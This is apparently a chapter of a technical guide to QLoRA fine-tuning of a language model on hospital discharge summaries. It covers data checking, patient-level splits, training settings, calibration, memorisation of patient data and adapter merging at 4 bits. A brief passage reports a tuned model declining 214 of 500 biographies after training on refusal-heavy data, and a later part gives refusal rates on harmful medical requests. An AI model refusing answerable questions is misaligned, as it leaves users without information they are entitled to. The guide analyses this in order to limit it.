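Here is an invented training answer: "Apixaban 5 mg twice a day for six months. Avoid ibuprofen. The anticoagulation clinic will review the dose after six weeks." The discharge summary gives only the drug and the dose. The four claims in this answer need different treatment.

| Claim | Source | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban 5 mg twice a day | The summary | Keep it |
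| Avoid ibuprofen | General medical knowledge | Keep it if the base model can recall it |
| Clinic review after six weeks | A hospital protocol | Add the protocol to the prompt, or cut the claim |
| For six months | Neither the summary nor any protocol | Replace it with "the summary does not give a duration" |

Staff should start by comparing all 1,000 answers with their summaries. At two minutes each, this would take about 33 hours, on top of the 170 that the clinicians spent writing the answers. The 400 answers set aside for choosing prompts and for the final comparison need checking too. If a reference answer in the test set includes an unsupported duration, such as "six months", a model that correctly reports no duration will lose a point. A language model could check the answers first, but it would have to run inside the hospital because the summaries are confidential.

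The next step is to test the base model on the general medical claims in the 600 training answers. The hospital can use Becker's procedure, asking five questions per claim and collecting two answers to each. It should test the 4-bit version of the model, since rounding can change individual answers and QLoRA will train that version. With two such claims per training answer, the model would have to generate 12,000 short replies, which should be feasible overnight on one graphics card.

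These questions contain no patient details, so the hospital could use an outside model to judge the replies. Exact text matching would be a poor substitute. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* found that text matching agreed with a human judge on only 71% of replies to MedQA questions, compared with 94% for a language model.

The hospital can keep the claims that the model recalls every time and those it recalls only sometimes, since maybe-known facts made good training examples. If the model never recalls a claim, the hospital can either put the source in the prompt or remove the claim. Adding the source makes sense only if the finished system will also supply it. If the clinic's protocol is in the prompt during training but not in use, the model will have learned to state review dates that it can no longer look up.

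The hospital should keep training answers that say the summary lacks the information, but it needs to control how many there are. In Becker's controlled test, about 15% of the training answers were refusals, and the version trained on known claims then declined 214 of 500 biographies. If staff ask for missing information about one time in ten, around 60 of the 600 training answers should report it missing. It would also help to include the same question about duration twice, once with a summary that gives the duration and once with a summary that doesn't, so that the model has to read the summary to answer correctly.

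Finally, the hospital should set aside some medical facts that the base model already gets right at least some of the time, and never train on them. It might choose 300 short questions, perhaps 200 that the model always answers correctly and 100 that it answers correctly only sometimes, including many about the drugs and conditions in the training answers. Choosing questions because the model did well on them inflates its first score, so staff should ask them all again with new prompts before training and use the second score as the baseline.

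They can then ask the tuned model the same questions. If the model correctly answered questions about apixaban's drug interactions before tuning but now gets them wrong, while its answers about asthma are unchanged, interference is a likely cause. The training answers about anticoagulants are the first place to look for unsupported claims.

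## Setting the training run: overfitting and overconfidence

The hospital now has to choose how long to train, how large an adapter to use and several other settings. Even a small adapter can overfit 1,000 short answers, because the risk depends on the adapter's size relative to its training data. The planned rank-16 adapter has about 42 million weights, which is only 0.5% as many as the model has but a lot for so little data.

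### Room to memorise everything

If the hospital's 1,000 answers average 80 tokens each, they total 80,000 tokens, and the adapter has about 525 weights for each token. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, cites the rules of thumb that a neural network can store about 2 bits per weight and that memorising a typical training set takes about 1 bit per token. The adapter could therefore store 84 million bits, about a thousand times what the answers require. Even a rank-1 adapter, with about 3 million weights, would have 75 times the necessary capacity.

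The 2-bit figure is a maximum, measured after very long training on synthetic data. A real run would store less, but the margin is wide enough that the conclusion holds.

*Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) trained a smaller adapter, with 11.5 million weights, on a few hundred mathematics problems, and the model overfit as expected. Between steps 200 and 1,000, the loss on the training problems fell from 0.210 to 0.004, which means the model could reproduce the example solutions almost token for token. Over the same steps, the loss on held-out problems rose from 0.374 to 0.826.

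### Splitting the answers by patient

The 200 answers that the hospital set aside for choosing prompts can also serve as a validation set for choosing training settings. The hospital is keeping the other 200 for the final comparison.

A random split of the 1,000 answers would test the model on discharge summaries it had already seen in training. Suppose the clinicians wrote five answers about each summary, and 60% of all the answers went into the training set. The chance that the training set included none of the other four answers about a test summary would be about 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so the model would have trained on the summaries behind 97% of the test answers. It could then get a drug right from memorized details of the patient, as may have happened with the insulin dose in the Chengdu diabetes study. The Brazilian guideline study shows how much this can matter, since its fine-tuned model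 scored 12 points higher on the statements it had trained on than on statements about other guidelines.

The hospital should therefore put all of a patient's admissions in only one of the three sets. It should also take the final 200 answers from the most recent months, because staff will use the model on future summaries, which may mention new drugs or follow a new template. If a patient in that set has earlier admissions, those should not go into the training set. A hospital with several sites could hold one back to test whether the model depends on local habits.

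Near-duplicate text from different patients can cause the same problem. Doctors copy text from one note to the next, and two routine hip replacements may have almost identical summaries. Software can flag pairs that share long runs of words, and each flagged group should stay in one set. Paraphrases generated to enlarge the data should also stay in the same set as their originals, so the team should split the data before paraphrasing.

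Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, used a more typical 80/10/10 split of 1,876 English discharge summaries. They mention no grouping by patient or date. The summaries covered four years, so a random split would have mixed old and new ones. The team warns that accuracy could drift if writing habits change, but this split could not measure that.

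### What each setting does

The starting values below are suggestions for the hospital's 600 training answers. Most of the evidence for them comes from LoRA experiments that did not test the effect of 4-bit storage.

| Setting | What it controls | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The number of adapter weights | 16 |
| Scaling factor, α | How strongly the adapter affects each layer's output | 32 |
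| Layers | Which weight matrices get an adapter | Every linear layer |
| Learning rate | The size of each training step | 0.0002, then 0.001 |
| Batch size | How many examples each step averages over | 8 |
| Epochs | How many times training goes through the data | Up to 3 |
| Dropout | The share of the adapter's inputs that training randomly sets to zero | 0.1 |
| Early stopping | Which saved version of the adapter to keep | Chosen by validation loss and accuracy together |

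**Rank.** The most systematic recent evidence comes from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026). It reports about a thousand training runs on data from four customers of Baseten, the researchers' employer, which sells AI infrastructure. Each main run used 5,000 examples for one epoch. Compared with rank 64, validation loss was higher by 0.006 to 0.010 at rank 8, by 0.003 to 0.006 at rank 16, and by less than 0.003 at rank 32. Raising the rank to 128 made almost no further difference.

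A loss 0.006 higher means the model gives the right token only about 0.6% less probability on average. The team did not check whether anyone could notice the difference in the answers. The hospital has about an eighth as many examples, so it has little reason to go above rank 16, and a lower rank won't prevent overfitting.

**Scaling factor.** A LoRA layer multiplies the product of its two adapter matrices by *s*, which most software sets to α divided by the rank, *r*. The adapter is a sum of *r* simple pieces, so dividing by *r* averages them, and the first training steps change the model by about the same amount at any rank. With α fixed at 32, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) suggests that the best learning rate generally falls as the rank rises.

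O'Neill and colleagues tried α values of 16, 32 and 64 at rank 64, and 32 was best in all four comparisons. Changing α has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, so it makes sense to keep α fixed and tune the learning rate.

**Layers.** Like the QLoRA team, Thinking Machines got better results from adapting every layer than from adapting only the attention layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion weights did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 0.24 billion, so the number of weights does not explain the difference.

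Thinking Machines compared losses and did not test for forgetting, so this advice may not conflict with Kaplan's finding that attention-only training spared old facts. The hospital has already removed unsupported facts from its answers, so it can start by training every layer. If the tuned model does badly on the 300 medical facts set aside earlier, an attention-only run is worth trying, though Kaplan found that old facts were harder to protect this way in models of this size.

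**Learning rate.** O'Neill and colleagues found that a LoRA learning rate of 0.001 was the best, or nearly the best, for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. That was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines measured a ratio of about 10, or perhaps 15 in runs of under 100 steps. By either estimate, a rate copied from a full fine-tuning guide will be far too low for LoRA.

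Setting the learning rate too high is worse than setting it too low. At 0.003, Llama 3.1 8B failed to improve on its untuned baseline in 16 runs. Even at 0.001, O'Neill and colleagues excluded four runs from their quality scores because the models wrote answers that did not end. At 0.001, gradually lowering the rate during training gave a validation loss 0.045 lower than keeping it constant.

The hospital will probably also train for more than one epoch, and high learning rates speed up memorisation. It could start with 0.0002, the rate Hudson and colleagues used, then try 0.001.

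**Batch size.** With 600 examples, a batch size of 8 gives 75 training steps per epoch, while the batch size of 50 that Hudson and colleagues used would give 12. A small graphics card can handle either, since it can process one example at a time and add up the gradients before each step. Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank. According to *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026), the best batch size depends on the size of the dataset and hardly at all on the rank or the model. The experiments in *Learning Rate Matters* suggest tuning the learning rate first, because changing the batch size afterwards brings little further gain.

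Dropout makes it harder for the adapter to rely on any one input. *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested a stronger version that randomly removes rows and columns of the adapter's matrices and averages several such versions when the model answers. In a language model with 184 million parameters, this raised accuracy on a small reasoning dataset from 85.2% to 88.1%. It also slowed down both training and answering, and accuracy fell when the dropout rate was too high. The evidence for the ordinary version in most LoRA software is weaker, but that version adds almost no computation.

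### When to stop

O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss began to rise after about two epochs. Training for longer did not improve answer quality, as scored by another language model, and made the models worse at following general instructions. Adding new examples lowered the loss, but training beyond about two epochs was still not worthwhile.

Hudson and colleagues trained a model for ten epochs, without early stopping, to judge whether sections of discharge summaries were "perfect". It agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the sections addressed to family doctors and 85.4% of those on medication changes. Clinicians had rated 90.3% of the medication sections perfect, so on data with the same proportion, always answering "perfect" would agree with clinicians more often than the model did.

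Ten epochs seem riskiest for the medication section. It had only about 180 imperfect examples, and the team added machine-paraphrased copies to balance the classes, so the model saw the same few examples even more often. We cannot tell whether the long training did harm, because the study does not compare ten epochs with fewer and the published figures for this section are inconsistent. With 90.3% perfect sections, the reported sensitivity of 97.1% and specificity of 73.0% would give 94.8% accuracy.

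Validation loss can rise without the model giving more wrong answers. Suppose the hospital's model answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ward stopped a patient's old blood-pressure tablets. The invented figures below are the probabilities it assigns to the correct answer to each question.

| Question | Probability after 2 epochs | Loss | Probability after 8 epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
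| 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Average loss | | 0.44 | | 0.94 |

The model gets four out of five answers right after two epochs and after eight, but between those points its average loss more than doubles and its confidence in the one wrong answer rises from 60% to 99%. Someone who checked only accuracy would miss this change, and the later model would give clinicians no warning that the answer was doubtful.

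Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, observed this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a LoRA adapter on 100,000 mathematics examples at a learning rate of 0.0002. Between epochs 3 and 10, accuracy on school mathematics problems went from 75.6% to 76.4%, while perplexity on the reference solutions rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. Some of that rise may be harmless, because a problem can have several valid solutions and the model may have shifted probability to a different one.

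However, average accuracy on six less familiar mathematics and science tests fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. Adding a harmless opening phrase, such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together", lowered the later model's accuracy by about 4 points, compared with 1.5 points for the earlier one.

The same paper includes a test closer to the hospital's scale, with 300 training examples of difficult science questions. Between epochs 2 and 10, perplexity rose from 4.5 to 40.5 and accuracy went from 21.6% to 25.0%. The questions normally come with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The test shows how fast perplexity can rise on a small dataset, but it is weak evidence about whether a useful skill survives.

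*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write long chains of reasoning did clearly better with many passes over a small dataset than with fewer passes over a larger one, even though its validation loss rose substantially. The hospital shouldn't copy that approach, because its short factual answers are a different kind of task, but it also shouldn't reject a version of the adapter just because the loss is slightly above the minimum.

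Ruan and colleagues compared ways of choosing which version of a model to keep. The version with the best validation perplexity came from epoch 2, and the one with the best validation accuracy came from epoch 9. The epoch 9 version scored 1.3 points higher on familiar tests but 2.7 points lower on unfamiliar ones. They recommend training for one to four epochs, then picking the version with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity is still reasonably low. In their experiments, averaging the adapters from epochs 3 and 10 also gave better results than either adapter alone on school mathematics and on the average of the unfamiliar tests.

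The hospital could save its adapter twice per epoch for three epochs and compare the six versions. Among versions with similar accuracy, it should prefer the one with the lowest loss, which is less likely to be confidently wrong.

### Differences between random seeds

Islam measured the variation between seeds on a large dataset, but it can be greater on a small one. In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model that classifies text, on a task with 2,500 examples. Under full fine-tuning, its average calibration error (how far confidence differs from accuracy) was 0.104, with a standard deviation of 0.045 between seeds, so one run could easily look twice as well calibrated as another.

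The validation set adds more noise. If the model answers 85% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 2.5 points. The hospital should not prefer one learning rate to another because the model scored 87% instead of 85% in a single run.

A better plan is to try a few settings once, then train the best two with three seeds each. With only 600 short answers, the extra runs should take little compute. If the two settings' scores overlap, the hospital can choose the one that needs less compute or the more cautious one. It should use the final 200 answers only once, at the end, because the best validation score from many runs will be partly due to luck.

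O'Neill and colleagues kept their seeds fixed, so the differences of a few thousandths in loss may be smaller than the variation between seeds. The differences in loss between learning rates were much larger and appeared across many models, which makes them more reliable.

### Patient details in the adapter

An adapter that memorises its training answers may also memorise any patient information they contain. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling*, models trained for 16 epochs predicted their training text almost perfectly, whether the dataset had 200 examples or 3,200. A larger dataset therefore does not protect individual records if training repeats them often enough.

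The most obvious danger is that a model will memorise identifiers. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune models on a dataset that pairs names with ID numbers. After 20 epochs, the models had memorised a substantial amount of it. But when the researchers joined many short examples into long sequences, the models memorised too little for the planned test of a privacy defence.

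*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports a more reassuring result for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on ChatDoctor, a set of dialogues between patients and doctors. The researchers tried to extract the training text and measured how closely the models' output resembled it. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the typical resemblance was lower after LoRA training than before. A moderate scaling factor and some dropout gave the best balance between privacy and useful answers.

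But median resemblance is the wrong measure for a hospital worried about rare leaks. If a model reproduces one patient's name and HIV status but nothing from the other 599 answers, the median will barely move.

The safest approach is to remove names, dates of birth and record numbers before training, as Hudson and colleagues did with a de-identification model. Unusual combinations of details, such as a rare disease and an occupation, could still identify someone, so the hospital should store the adapter as securely as patient records. It can also include a few invented patients with made-up record numbers in the training data for a trial run, then prompt the model with their names. If the model outputs those numbers, the settings allow too much memorisation.

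### Measuring overconfidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, software sorts the predictions into *M* groups, or bins, by confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

*N* is the total number of predictions and *n*ₘ the number in bin *m*. The other two terms are the share of predictions in that bin that are correct and their average confidence. Here is the calculation for ten invented predictions:

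| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 5 | 0.96 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 3 | 0.80 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2 | 0.60 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Total | 10 | 0.84 | 6/10 = 0.60 | | 0.24 |

The calibration error is 0.24, or 24 percentage points. Most of it comes from the answers with the highest model confidence, which clinicians would be least likely to check.

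Ten predictions are far too few for a reliable estimate, and even 200 would put an average of only 20 in each of ten bins. A low calibration error can also be misleading. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

### Remedies for overconfidence

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling. Before the software turns the model's scores into probabilities, it divides them by a single number, *T*, chosen to minimise the loss on validation data. If the scores for "yes" and "no" are 4 and 0, the model is 98% confident in "yes". With *T* = 2, its confidence falls to 88%. The top answer never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

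Other methods use the fact that a small dataset cannot pin down the adapter's weights. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced Laplace-LoRA, which starts from an adapter trained in the normal way. It then replaces the trained weights θ̂ with a bell-shaped distribution around them:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data})\approx \mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat\theta,\;(F+\lambda I)^{-1}\right)$$

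*F* measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ sets how close the weights should stay to zero. Where the data provide little information about a weight, *F* is small and the distribution is wide. The model's final probabilities are an average over many adapters drawn from this distribution. If those adapters give different answers, the averaged prediction is less confident.

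Ensembling does something similar by training several adapters with different seeds and averaging their probabilities. *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) used five adapters of only 30 MB each on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The ensemble usually improved both accuracy and calibration. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, barely reduced overconfidence at its usual strength. Making it at least 10,000 times stronger improved calibration but often lowered accuracy.

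*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) learns a distribution over adapters during training. The paper compares calibration errors for Llama 2 7B, in percentage points. In the first two columns, the models were tested on the same kind of question they had trained on. For the health questions, which come from MMLU, the model had trained on school science questions.

| Method | WinoGrande-S (everyday reasoning) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | Health questions |
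|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 30.8 | 26.1 | 34.2 |
| Dropout kept on while answering | 29.5 | 25.6 | 33.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.8 | 7.5 | 17.6 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4.9 | 9.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's headline claim that the method cuts calibration error by up to 84% comes from the fall from 30.8 to 4.9. That is the best of six results, and on ARC-Challenge simple temperature scaling did better. The comparison may also overstate the new method's advantage. The ordinary LoRA errors match those in Yang's 2023 paper on all six tests, so they probably come from that paper's experiments. The Bayesian-LoRA runs also used label smoothing, which trains a model towards less than full certainty and can reduce overconfidence by itself.

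The starting point was also unusually bad. WinoGrande-S has 640 training questions, about as many as the hospital has answers. Yang and colleagues trained on batches of four and saved the first version after 1,000 steps, or more than six epochs. After 5,000 steps, or about 31 epochs, the model was right 67.4% of the time with a calibration error of 31.2, which suggests that it was nearly always close to certain. Training for two epochs might do much less damage, but Yang and colleagues did not test that.

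Trojan and Gebala compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on six classification tasks and found them about equally well calibrated overall, so the adapter does not seem to be the cause of this overconfidence. LoRA's calibration error was half as large on one task (0.036 against 0.072) and somewhat larger on two others. Their model was far smaller than the hospital's and does not generate text, but the result fits the view that the main cause is too many passes over too little data. The effect of 4-bit storage is still unknown because these comparisons did not vary it.

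### Confidence in written answers

Most of these tests use multiple choice, where the model's confidence is the probability of the option it picks. Written answers have no such number. The model might split its probability between "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" and "apixaban 5 mg BD", which mean the same thing, so its confidence in each looks low even when their combined probability is high. It might also give every word of a false sentence a high probability because the sentence is fluent.

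*Bayesian-LoRA* includes one test with written reasoning, on competition mathematics, where the method lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 12.2 to 5.8. Temperature scaling lowered it only to 10.7. Comparable results for models tuned on clinical notes are hard to find. The closest evidence is from the health questions in the table, where even the best method left a calibration error of almost 13 points. Ordinary LoRA answered fewer than half of those questions correctly.

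The hospital can get a usable confidence score from a second prompt. After the model writes an answer, the software prompts it for a yes or no on whether the discharge summary supports that answer, and records the probability of "yes" against "no". Clinicians have to mark the model's answers to the 200 validation questions as supported or unsupported, so that the hospital can fit a temperature that calibrates these probabilities. This requires no further training of the model, and the temperature is hard to overfit because it is a single number.

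It could then send any answer with less than, say, 90% confidence to a pharmacist. Before relying on that rule, it should count how many wrong answers score above 90%. If the model made 30 mistakes on the validation questions and 20 of them scored above 90%, the rule would miss most errors, and staff would still have to check every answer against the summary.

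## Merging the adapter and serving in 4 bits

After training, the hospital has a 4-bit base model and a separate 16-bit adapter, and it can serve them in three ways. It can keep them separate, in which case the software adds the adapter's output to the base model's at every layer, as it did during training. It can merge the adapter into the base weights and save the result in 16 bits. Or it can merge them and round the merged weights to 4 bits again, which gives a single small file.

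Merging makes the model faster. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed a 4-bit model with and without a separate adapter. In their one test, the adapter added 5.6% to the time for reading the prompt and 24% to the time for writing the answer, so an answer that takes four seconds to write without the adapter would take about five with it.

Rounding makes the three arrangements different models, although they would give the same answers with exact arithmetic. A hospital that tests one and serves another has therefore not tested the model its staff will use.

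### One weight in each arrangement

In the earlier rounding example, NF4 rounded a weight of −0.050 to −0.0557 in a block with a scale of 0.080. Suppose the adapter learns to add 0.0012 to this weight. The training loss is then computed with a weight of −0.0545.

| What the hospital serves | Weight in use | Difference from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit base with a separate adapter | −0.0545 | 0 |
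| Adapter merged into the restored 4-bit weights, saved in 16 bits | −0.0545 | Almost 0 |
| Adapter merged into the original 16-bit weights | −0.0488 | +0.0057 |
| Adapter merged into the restored weights, then rounded to 4 bits | −0.0557 | −0.0012 |
| Adapter merged into the original weights, then rounded to 4 bits | −0.0420 | +0.0125 |

The restored weights are the 16-bit numbers that the software computes from the 4-bit file. Merging the adapter into the original weights instead removes the rounding error, but the adapter was trained to work with that error, which here is almost five times as large as the adapter's own change. Only a test can show whether the merged model is better or worse than the trained one.

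Rounding a second time can erase what the adapter learned. Dividing −0.0545 by the scale gives −0.681, and the nearest NF4 value is still −0.6962, so the weight returns to −0.0557. The adapter added 0.0012, but it would have to add at least 0.0068 for the weight to round to the next allowed value. An adapter works through millions of small changes that together push a layer's output in a useful direction. Losing one hardly matters, but if rounding removes nearly all of them, the result is close to the untuned model.

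Suppose the hospital instead merges into the original weights and then rounds. The original weight happened to lie near the midpoint between two allowed values, so adding 0.0012 moves it past the midpoint and changes its rounded value by the whole gap of 0.0137. Most weights do not lie so close to a midpoint. If they are spread evenly across the gap, adding 0.0012 will change the rounded values of about one in eleven, each by about eleven times the intended amount. The average change is then about right, but noisy. This kind of rounding can therefore preserve more of the adapter's effect than a second rounding of weights that are already on the 4-bit list.

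### Measured losses from merging

Wu, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space*, compared QLoRA with the adapter kept separate to QLoRA with the adapter merged and the weights rounded again. They used three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters and averaged three runs of each. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison on larger models, with the Llama model in NVFP4 and gpt-oss in MXFP4, two 4-bit formats designed for recent hardware. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

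| Study | Model and task | Untuned 4-bit model | Separate adapter | Merged and rounded again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, school mathematics | 25.9 | 38.2 | 24.8 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, school mathematics | 49.1 | 65.1 | 49.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, parsing spoken commands | 0.0 | 65.2 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, sorting bank customers' queries | 49.2 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
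| Li and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B, sorting bank customers' queries | 73.9 | 91.7 | 90.9 |

In the smaller models, merging the adapter and rounding the weights a second time removed the whole benefit of training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama kept about 15% of its gain. These results match the one-weight example, in which the second rounding returns the weight to its old value.

The larger gpt-oss model kept most of its gain. Li and colleagues traced this to their rounding software, which recalculated each block's scale. The adapter's small changes were enough to alter the scale in 30.2% of the blocks. When they applied the merge to those blocks alone, the model sorted news stories with 89.6% accuracy, about the same as with the full merge. Applying it only to the other blocks gave 74.7%, against 74.6% for the untuned model.

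More careful rounding, in which the software searched for the scales that best reproduced the merged weights, made gpt-oss worse, and its accuracy on the news task fell to 75.6%. If the base model is already in 4 bits and the update is tiny, the closest 4-bit copy of the merged model is usually the base model itself. GPTQ mostly avoided this problem. It rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for each error, using sample text to estimate how the errors affect the layer's output. With GPTQ, the merged Llama scored 91.5% on the bank queries and kept 94% of its gain.

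*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports a relative error of about 0.1% to 0.3% from merging the adapter and returning the weights to NF4 after each of several training stages. An adapter's entire change to the weights can be that small, so a low rounding error is not reassuring.

Rounding seems to do less harm to a model that was trained in 16 bits. In *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained 16-bit Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and then rounded them to NF4. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.473 to 0.594, and rounding lowered it only to 0.581. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost more than half of its gain. Li and colleagues expect rounding after 16-bit training to do as much harm as a second rounding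 does, but they did not test this, and Kumar's result for the 8-billion-parameter model suggests that it does less.

Merging into 16-bit weights can also lose very small updates. Near −0.0557, neighbouring values in BF16, the usual 16-bit format for language models, are about 0.00024 apart, so a change of 0.0012 survives but one below 0.00012 is rounded away. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this in a 120-billion-parameter model that they had deliberately changed as little as possible. The merged weights moved only 34% as far as the adapter specified, at an angle of about 75 degrees to the intended change. When they merged the same adapter into a release that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, the weights moved only 7% as far, and none of the 4-bit weights changed. An ordinary LoRA adapter trained on the same data lost most of its benchmark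 gain after merging.

The hospital's adapter will probably make larger changes, and a larger share of them will probably survive. In Sandha's run, the share that survived rose from 7% after five training steps to 34% after 100. There is less evidence on merging a QLoRA adapter into the original 16-bit weights, because the Massachusetts General Hospital experiment could not isolate the effect of that merge.

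Several methods avoid the second rounding or prepare the model for it. Sandha and colleagues round the merged weights at every training step, so that the loss reflects the weights they will release. When Li and colleagues trained with rounding this way, merging changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. In their tests, training only the block scales and leaving the 4-bit positions unchanged worked equally well. *LoTA-QAF* (2025) trains adjustments that move weights directly from one allowed value to another. The hospital doesn't need these methods if it can keep the adapter separate and accept slightly slower answers.

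### Medical models at 16, 8 and 4 bits

Keeping the adapter separate does not remove the rounding errors in the base model. In September 2026, Twagirayezu and Mitra published a study of how such errors affect medical answers. They tested two general models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three medical ones, BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and Med42-8B. They ran each model in 16 bits, then used GPTQ to make 8-bit and 4-bit copies.

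The study used five benchmarks:

- **MedQA:** 1,273 questions from American licensing exams, with four options each.
- **MedMCQA:** 1,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, also with four options.
- **Med-HALT:** 1,000 items on which the model has to detect hallucinated answers. Half of the answers are correct.
- **HealthBench:** 150 conversations that call for a written reply, scored against criteria from physicians. Only the three chat models took this test.
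- **MedSafetyBench:** 450 harmful medical requests, scored by how many the model refuses.

The 8-bit copies did about as well as the originals. None of their scores on the three tests with fixed answers fell by more than 0.004. The table shows the change from 16 bits to 4 bits on the first four benchmarks.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | Med-HALT | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.533 → 0.531 | 0.178 → 0.158 | 0.529 → 0.520 | 0.494 → 0.380 |
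| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.596 → 0.589 | 0.297 → 0.292 | 0.613 → 0.613 | 0.236 → 0.229 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.410 → 0.413 | 0.213 → 0.171 | 0.515 → 0.518 | Not tested |
| Meditron-7B | 0.277 → 0.277 | 0.590 → 0.590 | 0.500 → 0.500 | Not tested |
| Med42-8B | 0.610 → 0.569 | 0.272 → 0.260 | 0.659 → 0.634 | 0.300 → 0.328 |

Refusal rates varied far more between models than between precisions. At 16 bits, the models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of the harmful requests. At 4 bits, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, although its exam scores hardly changed. Meditron's refusal rate fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, while Llama's rose slightly.

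Twagirayezu and Mitra conclude that 8-bit storage is broadly safe but that hospitals should test each 4-bit model on each task. They also point to BioMistral's 19.7% relative loss on MedMCQA as a sign that medical training does not protect a model from damage from rounding.

### Problems with the clinical scores

Guessing would score 0.25 on MedMCQA, which has four options per question. BioMistral scored 0.213 before its weights were rounded, and Llama scored 0.178, although Llama answered more than half of the MedQA questions correctly. A capable model that scores below chance is probably failing to give some of its answers in the format the scoring software requires. BioMistral's further drop to 0.171 may therefore be weak evidence about its medical knowledge.

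The study's follow-up experiment supports this reading. GPTQ needs sample text for rounding, and the main experiment used 128 passages from Wikipedia. When Twagirayezu and Mitra replaced them with 128 MedQA questions, 4-bit Med42's score on MedMCQA rose from 0.260 to 0.561, about twice the score of the 16-bit original, while its MedQA score fell from 0.569 to 0.266. Changing the sample text cannot add or remove that much medical knowledge, but it could easily change how the model writes its answers.

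Med-HALT has a similar weakness. Guessing would score 0.5, and only Qwen and Med42 did clearly better. Meditron scored exactly 0.500 at all three precisions, as it would if it gave the same answer to every item. Because most of the models had little ability to detect hallucinations to begin with, the small losses on this test are weak evidence that 4-bit storage preserves that ability.

On HealthBench, each model graded its own replies. Llama's drop in score from 0.494 to 0.380 could mean that the 4-bit copy wrote worse replies, graded more harshly, or both. Med42's apparent improvement after rounding is ambiguous for the same reason. Using the same grader for all the copies would have separated the two effects.

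The most alarming result is a 26.8% relative fall in Qwen's score on emergencies, from 0.289 in 16 bits to 0.212 after rounding. The test had only 19 conversations, so the drop is equivalent to losing full credit on about one and a half of them. The 95% interval around the 16-bit score runs from 0.09 to 0.49, which includes the lower score. A hospital should test emergencies separately, but this result cannot show that rounding makes the model more dangerous in them.

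Med42's drop on MedQA from 0.610 to 0.569, or about 52 questions, is more credible because both scores are well above chance. But the follow-up experiment shows that Med42's MedQA score can collapse for reasons that probably have little to do with knowledge.

### After QLoRA training on 1,000 exam questions

In the test mentioned earlier, Twagirayezu and Mitra used QLoRA on 1,000 MedQA questions to try to repair the 4-bit models. They trained adapters on the attention layers for three epochs. The table includes scores calculated from the percentage changes they report.

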